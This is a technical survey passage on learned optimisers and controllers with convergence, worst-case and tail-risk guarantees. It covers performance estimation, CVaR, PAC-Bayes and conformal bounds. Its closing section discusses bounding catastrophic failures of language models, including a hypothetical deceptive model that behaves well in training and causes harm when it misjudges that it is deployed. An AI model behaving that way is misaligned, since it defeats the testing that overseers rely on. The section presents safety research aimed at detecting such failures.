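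*Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method* (Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut, 2023) shows that for every fixed α and β, the heavy-ball method either loses its speed advantage on quadratics or fails to converge on some smooth strongly convex function. *The Optimal Rate Constant of Heavy-Ball Momentum on Smooth Strongly Convex Functions* (Hernanz, 2026) calculates how much slower the method must be to guarantee convergence on the whole class. For κ = 10,000, Polyak's values cut the error on quadratics to a tenth in about 115 steps. To do the same for every function in the class, any choice of α and β needs at least about 2,900 steps in the worst case, compared with about 11,500 for plain gradient descent. The choice that comes close to this lower limit keeps roughly Polyak's momentum but uses steps about √κ/8 times shorter.

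Nesterov's method avoids most of this loss by measuring the slope slightly ahead, where momentum is about to carry it. It keeps its speed advantage on the whole class, so learned algorithms often start from it.

### Computing the worst function

Each training run produces a new list of step sizes, so proving a bound by hand for every list is impractical. Performance estimation, introduced by Yoel Drori and Marc Teboulle, computes a bound for any list by searching for the function on which the algorithm does worst.

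A search over all functions sounds hopeless, but in N steps the algorithm sees the function at only a few points. The search therefore needs only those points, the gradients and function values there, and a test of whether some function in the class fits them. For convex functions with curvature of at most L, the data fit if and only if every pair of points i and j satisfies

fᵢ ≥ fⱼ + gⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) + |gᵢ − gⱼ|²/(2L),

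where g is the gradient. The step-size rule expresses every point in terms of the starting point and the gradients. The conditions then involve only function values and inner products of these vectors, and they are linear in both. The inner products form a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues. Maximising the final error under these conditions is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve without getting stuck at a local maximum.

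The solution also contains a proof. Take one gradient step of size 1.5 on a function with L = 1 and a minimum value of 0 at the origin, starting at distance 1. Three of the pairwise conditions are

- f₁ ≤ f₀ − 1.5·g₀·g₁ − ½|g₀ − g₁|²,
- f₀ ≤ g₀·x₀ − ½|g₀|²,
- f₁ ≤ g₁·x₁ − ½|g₁|².

Since x₁ = x₀ − 1.5·g₀, adding half of each gives

f₁ ≤ ½·(s·x₀ − |s|²), with s = g₀ + g₁.

The right-hand side is at most 1/8, so the final value is too. The function ½x² reaches this limit, so no better bound exists for this step size. A step of 1 has a worst case of 1/6, on a flatter function, and a step of 1.9 gives a final value of 0.41 on ½x².

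In larger problems, the solver uses the dual program to find the right multipliers (here, three halves). *Implicit Primal-Dual Guarantees in Unconstrained First-Order Minimization* (2026) describes the dual as an optimisation over upper bounds on the worst case. Taylor, Hendrickx and Glineur (2015) report in *Smooth Strongly Convex Interpolation and Exact Worst-case Performance of First-order Methods* that the computed value is exact if the function has at least N + 2 variables. With fewer variables, it is still a valid upper bound. The program's size depends on the number of steps but not on the number of variables. *PEPit* (Goujaud, Moucer and colleagues, 2022) presents a Python package that builds the program from an algorithm written almost as a user would implement it.

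Performance estimation evaluates the whole sequence of steps, which matters because a step that is too long on its own can be useful when combined with another. For quadratics with curvatures between 1 and 10, two gradient steps of the best constant size leave up to 67% of the error. A step of 0.43 followed by one of 0.115 leaves at most about half, although repeating the first step alone would diverge for curvatures above 4.7. But on a function with its minimum at 0 and curvature 10 to the right and 1 to the left, the same pair moves the point from 1 to −3.3 and then to −2.9. This pair would pass a test on quadratics, while performance estimation over all smooth strongly convex functions would detect that it can increase the error.

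### Training with the worst case in the loss

Sambharya, Bok and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness*, include this bound in training. For a fixed number of steps K, they learn a step size and a momentum value for each step. The certified worst case is the smallest γ that performance estimation can establish in

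error after K steps ≤ γ·(starting distance from the solution)².

The training loss is the average error on ten sample problems plus

10·max(0, γ − γ_target)².

Each update solves one semidefinite program and differentiates its solution to find how γ changes with the step sizes. As with the penalties on unstable gains, the guarantee comes from a final check, which solves the program again to compute γ for the finished step sizes.

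The method also works for more complicated solvers that handle constraints. The table gives the average number of steps needed to reach an error of 0.0001 (0.001 for the quadcopter) on 1,000 new problems, with γ in brackets. Because the error measure differs between problems, γ values can be compared only within a row. After the K learned steps, the program continues with the standard method.

| Problem | Standard method | Trained on the average only | Trained with the penalty |
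|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 484 (0.011) | 31 (no finite γ) | 39 (0.772) |
| Same, stricter target | 484 (0.011) | 31 (no finite γ) | 101 (0.219) |
| Sparse coding | 60 (0.010) | 22 (no finite γ) | 29 (0.100) |
| Non-negative least squares | 45 (3.06) | 18 (no finite γ) | 36 (0.692) |
| Quadcopter control | 3,532 (0.071) | 26 (2.15) | 19 (0.099) |
| Robust Kalman filtering | 328 (0.071) | 31 (0.202) | 30 (0.060) |

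The penalised algorithms needed far fewer steps than the standard ones in most rows, but the effect on the worst case varied. For logistic regression and sparse coding, the learned algorithm had a much weaker worst-case guarantee than Nesterov's method, so it was faster on typical problems partly because it gave up performance on unusual ones. For non-negative least squares and Kalman filtering (tracking a vehicle from noisy measurements), training improved both speed and the worst-case guarantee. On the quadcopter, the penalty cut γ to about a twentieth, and the algorithm also reached the required accuracy sooner.

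An experiment in sparse coding, where the task is to reconstruct a signal from a few basic patterns, shows how much the certificate can help when conditions change. Sambharya and colleagues tripled the variance of the signals' components without retraining. The algorithm trained only on the average diverged, and its final error was at least 100 million times its starting error. The penalised algorithm's error after 30 steps was a sixth of that of Nesterov's method. The penalised algorithm's step sizes were all below 2/L, the stability limit for plain gradient descent. An earlier method that learned step sizes without momentum had set nearly all of them above that limit, and it also diverged.

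Such a certificate covers every possible signal in the sparse-coding test, but in logistic regression it covers only datasets whose L is at most the largest value among the ten training problems, so a user has to check L before relying on it for new data. The bounds can also be pessimistic because they allow for any function in the class and any starting point at a given distance, while the algorithm always starts from zero and is used on only one family of problems. Sambharya and colleagues trained for at most 40 steps because the semidefinite program grows with each step.

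### A proven algorithm plus a fading correction

For longer runs, the alternative is to build convergence into the algorithm. Martin, Manchester and Furieri (2025), in *Learning to Optimize with Guarantees*, start from an algorithm with a proved convergence rate and add a learned term v:

x(t+1) = base(x(t)) + v(t), with |v(t)| ≤ p(t)·γᵗ.

Here γ, a number below 1, is the factor by which the base algorithm shrinks the distance to the solution at each step, no longer the certified worst case, and p is a polynomial. A neural network can choose v using all the information available to the algorithm so far. The program limits only the size of v, by passing the network's output through tanh and multiplying the result by the fading factor.

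The proof adds up the corrections. If d is the starting distance and p is a constant C, the distance after t steps is at most

γᵗ·(d + C·t/γ).

The exponential factor eventually outweighs the growth in brackets, so the algorithm converges for any network weights. But with γ = 0.9 and d = C = 1, the bound first rises to about 4.3 at around step 9 and falls below 1 only after step 34. A larger C allows the algorithm to move further from the solution before converging, and a bad correction can push it away even if it starts at the solution. The guarantee therefore concerns eventual convergence, whereas performance estimation bounds the error after a given number of steps.

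Martin and colleagues also prove the converse, that every suitable algorithm with the same convergence rate has this form. Given a target algorithm, they let v be the difference between its next point and the point the base algorithm would choose. As the target algorithm approaches the solution, its steps and those the base algorithm would take from the same points both shrink at the rate γ, so v must shrink as well. The result resembles the Youla form, in which every stabilising controller can be obtained by adding a stable term to a single one.

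The theorem has three conditions:

- The base algorithm must shrink the distance at every step, not just in the long run.
- A small change in the current point must cause at most a proportionally small change in the base algorithm's next point.
- The target algorithm's moves must fade at the rate γ, which excludes algorithms that keep jumping between equally good solutions.

Gradient descent with a suitable step size meets the conditions on the base algorithm. Nesterov's method does not, because its distance to the solution can rise temporarily. For such methods, Martin and colleagues allow a correction only at every Nth step, which slows the guaranteed rate. Suppose the base algorithm's distance to the solution after t steps is at most 10·0.9ᵗ times the starting distance. Corrections must then be at least 22 steps apart. At 22 steps apart, the guaranteed factor is 0.9993 per step, and at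 100 it is 0.921. More frequent corrections give the network more influence but slow the guaranteed convergence.

In one experiment, Martin and colleagues trained a correction to Nesterov's method on 1,024 systems of linear equations that are very sensitive to small errors, with condition numbers around 10⁸. The learned algorithm first moved uphill, which built momentum faster, and then made better early progress than the standard method on new systems. When they removed the size limit on v, training became numerically unstable, so they shortened the training runs from 10,000 steps to 30. The resulting optimiser could diverge when run for more than 30 steps, even on problems from the training distribution.

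In the second experiment, the learned algorithm planned the actions of a simple simulated plant with limited control force. It reduced the closed-loop cost when there was time for only a few steps per decision, even though the plant's states in operation were distributed differently from those in training. The corrections also kept every intermediate plan within the force limit, so the program could stop at any step with a usable action.

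### Between average and worst-case training

A designer may want protection against unusual problems without preparing for the worst function in the class. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (Ranjan, Park and Stellato, 2026) sets the level of protection with a radius ε. The method runs the algorithm on each training problem and records the function values and inner products that performance estimation uses. An adversary then changes these records to make the average loss as high as possible. The average size of the changes can be at most ε, and each changed record must still describe a possible run on some function in the class. Training looks for the step sizes that minimise the resulting loss.

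When ε is close to zero, the adversary can change almost nothing, and the method reduces to training on the average loss. When ε is large enough, the adversary can turn every record into the worst possible run, so the training objective becomes the worst-case loss. For values in between, the adversary can concentrate its changes on a few runs, so step sizes that nearly fail on some training problems score badly.

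Ranjan and colleagues prove that, for a suitable ε, the expected loss on new problems is at most the adversarial loss computed in training. For the step sizes that minimise this adversarial loss, they also prove that the expected loss is at most the lowest possible training average plus an amount proportional to ε, and at most the best worst-case loss achievable by any step sizes in the allowed range. Like the PAC bound on a controller's loss, all three bounds hold only with high probability and limit only the average over new problems. A deterministic bound for every function in the class requires a separate run of performance estimation on the final step sizes.

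The radius in the theorem is also hard to use in practice. Its main term shrinks like N^(−1/q), where N is the number of training problems and q is the number of values in each record. For ten steps of a smooth method, q is 89, so halving this term requires 2⁸⁹ (about 6×10²⁶) times as many problems. Ranjan and colleagues call the radius conservative and instead choose ε by cross-validation, testing several values on held-out data, so the theorem does not directly certify the step sizes in their experiments.

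The experiments support the compromise. On logistic regression problems like those in training, the average-trained algorithm solved the most problems and the worst-case algorithm solved the fewest. When Ranjan and colleagues scaled up the data, which raises L, the average-trained algorithm's average loss no longer fell with more steps. The robust algorithm solved all of these scaled problems to a relative tolerance of 0.001, and at 0.0001 it solved more of them than the worst-case algorithm.

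On a sparse-coding task with larger signals than in training, the algorithm trained for average performance still solved many of the problems, but its mean loss rose sharply, apparently because it diverged on a small number of them. The robust algorithm avoided these tail failures.

Training this way takes a lot of computation, since every update requires solving a conic program that grows quickly with the number of steps. The method learns only fixed numbers, such as step sizes and momentum values. It does not cover rules such as line search, which tries several step sizes on the given problem and keeps one that works. Ranjan and colleagues do not claim that learned schedules should replace such rules in general-purpose solvers.

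## Limiting the tail when only its probability can be bounded

Guarantees based on Lyapunov functions or performance estimation require a description of every plant, disturbance or function they cover. Designers who have only a simulator or a set of recordings can still make severe failures rarer, or limit how often they happen. But each available method limits a different quantity, and most of these limits do not rule out an individual catastrophe.

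### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases. In the earlier fleet of 10,000 plants, 9,999 have a loss of 1.33 over 50 steps, and the unstable one has a loss of 155. The worst 1% consists of 100 plants, so its mean loss is

(99 × 1.333 + 154.6)/100 ≈ 2.87.

| Worst fraction | Plants counted | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the ordinary mean) | 10,000 | 1.35 |
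| 5% | 500 | 1.64 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.87 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 16.7 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 155 |

At the common levels of 5% and 1%, CVaR still averages the failure with normal plants. Suppose a more cautious controller multiplies the deviation by 0.82 per step in every plant. All the loops are stable, and each has a loss of 3.05. At the 1% level, this controller scores worse than the one that destabilises a plant. At the 0.1% level it scores better, with a CVaR of 3.05 compared with 16.7. CVaR therefore exposes a failure clearly only if the chosen fraction is not much larger than the failure's probability, which the designer usually doesn't know.

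Percentiles, which risk analysts call value at risk, are even less informative. The 99th percentile of the fleet's losses is 1.33, and it would not change if the bad plant's loss were a billion.

For training, CVaR at the worst fraction q has a convenient form:

CVaR = the minimum over t of t + mean(max(0, loss − t))/q.

The algorithm adjusts the threshold t together with the controller, and only cases with a loss above t influence the controller. At the 1% level, that is about ten cases in a batch of 1,000. If the batch doesn't include the unstable plant, CVaR is 1.33 at every level.

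### Risk-constrained LQR

For linear plants, one kind of risk-averse controller has an explicit formula. In *Risk-Constrained Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, Tsiamis, Kalogerias and colleagues (2020) minimise the usual LQR cost while limiting a variance instead of a CVaR. At each step they compare the cost of the state with the forecast made one step earlier. The expected squared differences, summed over the run, must stay below a set limit.

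Their simplest example is a flying robot on a line, with x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t+1). A gust of size β arrives with probability 1/β, and otherwise w is zero, so the average push is always 1. The optimal controllers are

u(t) = −x(t) − 1 − (β − 2)·μ/(1 + 2μ),

where μ sets the aversion to risk. For β = 20, a gust comes once in 20 steps on average, and the formula gives the following positions.

| μ | Position without a gust | Position after a gust | Mean squared position |
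|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary LQR) | −1 | 19 | 19 |
| 0.5 | −5.5 | 14.5 | 39 |
| unlimited | −10 | 10 | 100 |

The cautious robot waits on the side the gusts come from. This almost halves its largest displacement but makes its average performance five times worse.

The method raises LQR's penalty on directions of the state that are both costly and noisy, and it shifts the state away from the side where the noise has its long tail. For any fixed μ, the closed loop is stable over long horizons if the usual LQR conditions hold and the plant model is exact. The noise may have heavy tails as long as its fourth moment is finite, whereas older methods that penalise the exponential of the cost exclude many such distributions.

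In a simulation with occasional strong gusts, the method produced large state costs much less often than ordinary LQR did. The robot did slightly worse in light wind and used more control effort. The method limits an expected variance, so a gust larger than any before can still push the robot arbitrarily far.

### Extrapolating from moderately bad cases

At the 0.1% level, only 50 of 50,000 simulated runs determine the CVaR. Extreme value theory estimates such a far tail from a larger number of moderately bad losses. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses extreme value theory to train neural networks.

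The method picks a threshold u and looks at how far losses exceed it. For many distributions, the excess over a high threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(loss − u > y, given loss > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. The tail falls exponentially when ξ = 0, and its mean is infinite when ξ ≥ 1, which makes CVaR infinite too.

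Suppose 5% of losses exceed 10, by 2 on average. The estimated mean of the worst 0.1% is then

10 + 2·[1 + (50^ξ − 1)/ξ],

where 50 is the ratio of 5% to 0.1%. This gives 19.8 as ξ approaches zero, 25.3 for ξ = 0.25 and 30.9 for ξ = 0.4. The answer depends heavily on the shape of the tail, which the data determine only roughly.

In each training round, the algorithm tries 20 thresholds between the 80th and 99th percentiles and tests how well the Pareto form fits. It then computes ξ and σ from the mean and variance of the excesses, and adjusts the network to lower the estimated CVaR. If no threshold is acceptable, it uses the ordinary CVaR of the sample. The proof that the estimate converges to the true CVaR assumes that the tail above the threshold is exactly Pareto, with ξ below one half. Pérez Mendoza and Godin point out that passing the test does not establish that this assumption holds.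 The formula for ξ also always gives a value below one half, so it understates how heavy the tail is when the true ξ is one half or more.

The test task was hedging in a simulated market with rare upward jumps, where a network decides each day how much stock to hold against a possible payout on an option. On 100,000 ordinary market paths, the network trained with the method performed almost the same as one trained on the sample CVaR. On 3,000 paths from the most expensive 0.1% of outcomes, its mean loss was 10.0, compared with 17.5 for the CVaR network, and its largest loss was 84, compared with 114. The advantage persisted with 50,000 to 400,000 training paths.

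The jumps in this market vary in size, so moderate losses help predict extreme ones. This does not hold for the fleet of plants, because 9,999 plants have identical losses and the failure has a separate cause. A sample without the unstable plant has no excesses to extrapolate from. Even when the tail model fits, the method improves the training signal but does not bound the CVaR of the finished controller.

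### Bounds from sampled runs

Testing a finished controller in a simulator can give bounds on its performance. Each run yields one cost, and statistical bounds on that cost can be computed without equations for the plant. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives such bounds for the failure probability, percentiles, the mean and CVaR. Each bound is wrong with probability at most δ, however complex the robot is.

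For k failures in n runs, the upper bound on the failure probability is the largest q at which k or fewer failures would still have probability δ or more. With no failures and δ = 5%, this gives the 3/n rule. The largest cost in 299 independent runs is an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 299 costs fall below that percentile is at most 0.99^299, or just under 5%.

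CVaR is harder, because a sample can always miss a rare case with an enormous cost. Vincent and colleagues therefore require an upper limit on the cost, which they call J_ub. (A limit on how fast the tail falls would also do.) Their formula assigns this limit to the top fraction

ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

of all cases and uses the sample for the rest.

In the fleet, suppose that no loss can exceed 155 and that 30,000 random draws all have a loss of 1.33. With δ = 5%, ε is 0.71%, so the formula assigns a loss of 155 to 71% of the worst 1%. The resulting bound is 110, far above the true value of 2.87, because ε shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. A more direct argument uses the fact that none of the draws exceeded 1.33, which implies with 95% confidence that losses above 1.33 have a probability of at most 0.01%. Even if all of those losses are 155, the worst 1% averages at most 2.87.

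Clipping the cost ensures that an upper limit exists, but the bound then applies to the clipped cost.

All these bounds also assume that the runs are independent and that the simulator reproduces reality exactly. Vincent and colleagues extend them to allow for a stated mismatch between the simulator and reality. For example, if the simulator's probabilities may be off by up to one percentage point, a failure bound of 0.3% becomes 1.3%, and more simulated runs can never bring it below 1%.

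Choosing a controller by its test results requires another correction. With 20 candidates, dividing δ by 20 makes all 20 bounds hold at once with the original confidence. If the chosen controller completed 1,000 runs without a failure, this correction doubles the bound on its failure rate from 0.3% to 0.6%.

### Controllers chosen with the same data

Training selects from infinitely many parameter values, so the designer can't divide δ by the number of candidates. PAC-Bayes bounds replace that number with a measure of how strongly the data influenced the choice. Before seeing the data, the designer fixes a probability distribution over controllers, called the prior. Training then produces a second distribution, called the posterior, and the designer draws the controller from it.

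Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, apply a bound of this kind to neural controllers. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the data and the draw,

true mean cost ≤ training mean + (ln r + ln(1/δ))/λ + λC²/(8S).

S is the number of recorded disturbance sequences, C is an upper limit on the cost, and λ is a constant that the designer picks in advance. The ratio r is the drawn controller's posterior probability density divided by its prior density. If the prior gives 20 candidates equal probability and the posterior puts all its probability on one of them, r is 20. The two logarithms then add up to ln(20/δ), the same correction as dividing δ by 20.

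For costs between 0 and 1, 1,000 sequences and δ = 5%, the recommended λ is about 155. The bound then exceeds the training mean by 0.04 for a controller fixed in advance and by 0.06 for the best of 20 controllers. If the data raise the density so much that ln r is 100, the gap is 0.68 and the bound guarantees little.

The optimal posterior keeps r small by multiplying the prior density by exp(−λ × training cost). This shifts weight toward controllers with lower training cost without putting all of it on the one with the lowest.

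Like the PAC bounds described earlier, this bound limits only the mean cost. Its proof also requires a bounded cost, so Boroujeni and colleagues pass the cost through tanh. A rare divergence then barely raises the mean, as with the capped losses in the fleet.

They close this gap by combining the bound with guaranteed stability. The controllers use the structure that Galimberti and colleagues developed for plants that are already stable, so every controller drawn from the posterior gives a stable loop. The stability guarantee is deterministic, but it requires exact knowledge of the plant's equations and covers only disturbances with finite total energy. The bound is probabilistic and concerns how well the stable controller performs on new disturbances.

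They tested the combination on two simulated robots that pass through a narrow gap, with 32 recorded starting conditions. On new starting conditions, controllers trained only on the average cost had collision rates of around 5%, compared with 0.65% to 0.91% for those trained with PAC-Bayes. For one of the two network types, the rate under average-cost training varied widely between training runs. The stability proof does not cover collisions.

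For these networks, which have about 900 parameters, the plain bound exceeded 1 with up to 128 sequences, so it was uninformative. Using part of the data to learn a better prior brought it below 1, even with four sequences. The measured costs stayed below the bounds. The computed bounds assume that the controller is sampled from the exact optimal posterior, but the experiments used samples from an approximation.

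Clipping isn't always necessary. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (Herceg, 2026) bounds the mean of the ordinary quadratic cost for linear plants, assuming that the disturbances are normally distributed. This assumption constrains the tail, so the cost needs no upper limit. The paper also transfers the bound from a randomly drawn controller to a single fixed one, the posterior mean, which is more practical for an engineer.

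### Error rates over time

Conformal methods require only that the data be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. This condition is weaker than independence. Suppose a robot has recorded how far pedestrians strayed from its forecasts in 99 similar encounters. The forecast error in the next encounter is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the probability that it exceeds the 95th smallest recorded error is at most 5%.

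Within a single run, consecutive states depend on each other and on the robot's actions, so they are not exchangeable. Vincent and colleagues note that a common remedy in robotics is to treat each whole run as one data point.

Adaptive conformal methods give up the condition altogether. At each step the robot keeps a margin q(t) around the forecast. Let e(t) be 1 if the pedestrian strays beyond the margin and 0 otherwise, and let α be the error rate the designer accepts. The robot then updates the margin:

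q(t+1) = q(t) + η·(e(t) − α).

Each error widens the margin, and each success narrows it slightly. Adding up the updates over T steps and dividing by η·T gives

(average of e) − α = (q(T+1) − q(1))/(η·T).

Suppose no forecast error exceeds B. The margin then shrinks whenever it is above B, because no step counts as an error, and grows whenever it is below zero, because every step does. A margin that starts between 0 and B therefore stays within a range of width B + η, and the error rate over T steps differs from α by at most (B + η)/(η·T).

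With B = 5 metres, η = 0.1, α = 1% and 100,000 steps, the error rate must lie between 0.949% and 1.051%. The guarantee is deterministic and holds for every sequence, even one chosen by an adversary who sees each margin first.

The guarantee permits around 1,000 errors and treats an error of a centimetre the same as one of five metres. If the pedestrian stays within 0.2 metres of the forecast for 10,000 steps, the robot's margin shrinks to 0.3 metres or less. If the pedestrian then jumps five metres to the side, the jump exceeds the margin by at least 4.7 metres, and the resulting collision counts as one error.

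A bound on the error rate alone is also easy to satisfy. A robot can ignore the data and still keep its long-run error rate within 1% by using a five-metre margin for 99 of every 100 steps and no margin for the other. The adaptive method is useful in practice because it follows the data with smaller margins, and the bound doesn't measure how well it does this.

### A cap on almost every case

Dilution disappears if training limits each case separately. A pointwise constraint requires

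loss(case) ≤ c for almost every case,

so that exceptions have a total probability of zero. The fleet satisfies a limit of 2 on its mean loss, which is 1.35. It violates a pointwise limit of 2, because one plant has a loss of 155.

A training algorithm can enforce such limits with a separate weight for each case:

weight_new = max(0, weight + η·(loss − c)).

The algorithm then minimises the mean loss plus the weighted sum of the violations. Cases below the cap keep a weight of zero. With η = 0.01, a single update gives the unstable plant a weight of about 1.5, while its share of the mean is 0.0001. If the plant stays above the cap, its weight continues to grow, so the algorithm can't offset its failure with small gains in other cases.

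The cap has to be achievable. If no controller can bring some case below it, perhaps because of a faulty recording, that case's weight grows without limit and dominates training. The designer can penalize violations instead of forbidding them, but a large enough gain elsewhere may then outweigh the penalty for a failure.

Finite data can't prove that a controller always satisfies the constraint. If a test on fresh cases finds no violations, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation, but that bound is never zero.

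In convex problems, the training cases can support a similar claim. With d parameters, at most d of the cases typically determine the solution, and removing any other case leaves it unchanged. A new case that violates the cap would have been one of those d cases if the training data had included it. By symmetry, the probability that a new case violates the cap is at most d/(n + 1), averaged over possible training sets of n cases. For two parameters and 10,000 plants, this bound is 0.02%. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so it requires fresh test cases or a PAC-Bayes bound to support such a claim.

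Extending the cap from sampled cases to all cases would require a limit on how much the loss can change from one case to another. Verifiers use such limits when they check whole boxes of states, but they get the limits from a model.

### Certified improvement over a baseline

A designer who wants to replace a working program may need to know only that the replacement is better, including in the tail. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) presents TAILOR, a system in which a language model writes small programs that allocate computing resources. TAILOR runs each candidate and the existing program (the baseline) on the same workloads. It takes the difference in cost on each workload and minimises the mean of the worst 5%.

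Comparing each pair on the same workload separates poor decisions from difficult workloads, on which even the best program performs poorly. In one task, a program admits requests to a graphics processor with limited capacity, and the baseline accepts them in order of arrival. The table shows averages over five runs of the language model. Negative numbers in the last column are improvements.

| Training objective | Mean improvement | Workloads worse than baseline | Mean change in worst 5% |
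|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 29.8% | 7.5% | +9.2% |
| Mean difference, with harder workloads added | 39.0% | 10.4% | +12.2% |
| 95th percentile of differences | 12.3% | 0.2% | −4.1% |
| CVaR of differences | 12.3% | under 0.01% | −6.0% |

The programs trained on the mean rejected low-value requests to keep room for more valuable ones. On short workloads, the more valuable requests never came, so capacity went unused. Adding harder workloads did not help, because gains on long workloads still outweighed these losses in the objective. The programs trained on CVaR limited how many requests they rejected early on.

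A negative CVaR of the differences also implies a smaller gap to the best possible solution, even though TAILOR never computes that solution. The candidate's gap is the baseline's gap plus the difference between the two programs. The worst 5% of a sum can't average more than the worst 5% of each part added together, so

CVaR(candidate's gap) ≤ CVaR(baseline's gap) + CVaR(difference).

The mean must improve too, because the mean of all differences can't exceed the mean of the worst ones.

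TAILOR then tests the finished program on about 28,000 new workloads and computes a 99% upper bound on the CVaR, using a formula like that of Vincent and colleagues. It issues a certificate if the bound is negative. It certified 24 of 35 runs across seven tasks. Three tasks passed in all five runs, and one, an online packing problem, passed in none. TAILOR had ruled out an eighth task in advance because the baseline was already provably optimal on 35.5% of its workloads, which left no room to improve the worst 5%.

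The certificate requires M, an upper limit on how much worse the candidate can be on any workload. At this sample size, the formula assigns M to 18% of the worst-5% group, so a candidate can pass only if M is less than about 4.5 times the mean improvement in the rest of that group. Karimi and colleagues derived the limits by hand from the programs. Some programs for offline tasks compare their solution with the baseline's and return the better one, which alone guarantees that M is zero. Online programs lack this guarantee because they can't undo their earlier decisions.

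The 99% confidence applies to each candidate separately, so among 35 candidates the expected number of false certificates could be as high as 0.35. The certificate covers only solution quality, and only on the test's workload distribution. On new server-placement workloads, many of the generated programs exceeded their time limit.

Even a correct certificate permits a catastrophic case. Suppose the fleet's old controller multiplies the deviation by two thirds per step in every plant, for a loss of 1.8 each. The new controller lowers this to 1.33 in 9,999 plants and destabilises the last one, which raises that plant's loss by 153. The worst 5% of the differences consists of 500 plants, and their mean is

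(152.8 − 499 × 0.467)/500 ≈ −0.16.

By this measure, the new controller is better in both the mean and the tail. It would still fail a certification test on 28,000 plants, because M is far too large for that sample, but it would probably pass a test on around 850 million.

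## Bounding rare severe failures of large neural networks

The water level in the tank follows a known equation, instability has an exact definition, and three inequalities determine which gains are stable. A large language model has none of these. It interacts with people, websites and other programs, which no one has equations for, and catastrophe has no formal definition that a program could check. Existing verifiers also handle only small networks. Wu and colleagues needed 13 hours for a drone with six state variables, while there are about 10^94 possible prompts of just 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000.

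As a result, no one knows of a region of weights in which a language model is certain to avoid serious harm. Researchers have proposed weaker substitutes. Some of these methods estimate how often a severe failure would occur, or how bad the worst one would be. Others limit how far a model can depart from a trusted one, or check its actions against a mathematical model of the world.

### Worst-case training

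In 2018 Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, argued that good average performance on the training data is not enough for powerful AI systems, because a single failure could do irreversible damage. He considered the difficulty of achieving good worst-case performance one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current methods might be impossible.

Christiano focused on malign failures, in which a system remains competent but pursues an unintended goal. Benign failures, in which a system copes badly with a new situation, can also be dangerous, but he thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them entirely. He aimed for a model that never produces an output that a more capable overseer would judge catastrophic.

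The most direct method is adversarial training. A program or a team of people searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and the developer trains the model on the inputs they find. Neural Lyapunov control is similar, but its verifier can establish that no counterexample remains. Without a verifier, the developer can't tell when the search is complete. Christiano imagined a case in which finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. Searching a thousand times longer would then find only about ten more failures, and the model could still encounter others in use.

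Verification would require a specification of what counts as a catastrophe, and Christiano suggested using a learned model of the overseer for this. This model could be much slower than the model being tested, because it would not have to run during deployment. But verification may require evaluating the specification far more often than training does, and the learned overseer would have to be accurate even on inputs unlike any in its training data.

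He also suggested looking inside the network. A network becomes competent only at what it does during training, so a malign failure would have to use parts of the network that are also active on ordinary data. An inspector could find those parts without finding the input that triggers the failure, but this helps only if the inspector can understand what the parts do.

### Estimating catastrophe from a network's internals

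The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to calculate how likely a catastrophe is without finding an input that causes one. The quantity to estimate is

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D,

where M is the model and D is a distribution of inputs. C is a catastrophe detector, a program that returns 1 if the model's output would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. If the probability is 10^−12, random testing would need about three trillion trials without a failure to establish a limit that low.

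One motive for the plan is that a model might be deceptive, behaving well in training and causing harm later. Such a model will occasionally misjudge whether it is in training. If that mistake happens once in a trillion inputs, a red team (people who search for harmful behaviour) would probably never see it. But catastrophic actions are complicated, so a harmless model would take one by chance far less often than that. Even a rough estimate of the probability of a catastrophic action could therefore distinguish the two models.

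The estimate would come from the network's internal structure. Suppose the detector responds only when an output is extreme in 20 particular directions at once, and the internal feature behind each direction is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, they are all active at once with probability (1/100)^20 = 10^−40, which is far too small to measure by random sampling.

One version of the method passes a probability distribution through the network instead of single inputs. It approximates the distribution of the activations, the numbers that the neurons output, layer by layer. The simplest approximation is a normal distribution with the correct means and covariances.

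Approximating a neuron's output with a normal distribution of the same mean and variance can severely underestimate the probability of extreme values. Suppose the input to a ReLU neuron follows a standard normal distribution, and the detector responds when the output exceeds 5. The true probability of a response is 2.9×10^−7. The output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58, and a normal distribution with these values exceeds 5 with a probability of only 1.6×10^−15. This estimate is too low by a factor of more than 100 million because typical inputs determine the mean and variance. According to the Alignment Research Center, finding a measure of fit that is sensitive to the tail is a major open question.

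The layered approach also discards information about how the network computed each number. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes the same function again and checks that the results agree. The results always agree, but an approximation that treats them as independent coin flips puts the probability of agreement at 50%. To avoid this error, the method would have to describe all the layers together.

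Accurate estimates for every possible network are probably out of the question, since the general problem is at least NP-hard, but reasonable guesses are sometimes easy. Take the logical formula

(A or not C or D) and (not B or C or not E) and (B or not D or E).

Each bracket is true for 7/8 of all possible assignments of the five variables. If the brackets were independent, the whole formula would be true with probability (7/8)³, or about 0.67. The exact probability is 20/32, or 0.625. Estimating the probability this way works on average for random formulas, but it can fail badly if someone chose the formula to be true unusually often. Training similarly chooses a network's weights. The Alignment Research Center hopes to start from the estimate for a random network and update it with all the information that training used to produce the weights.

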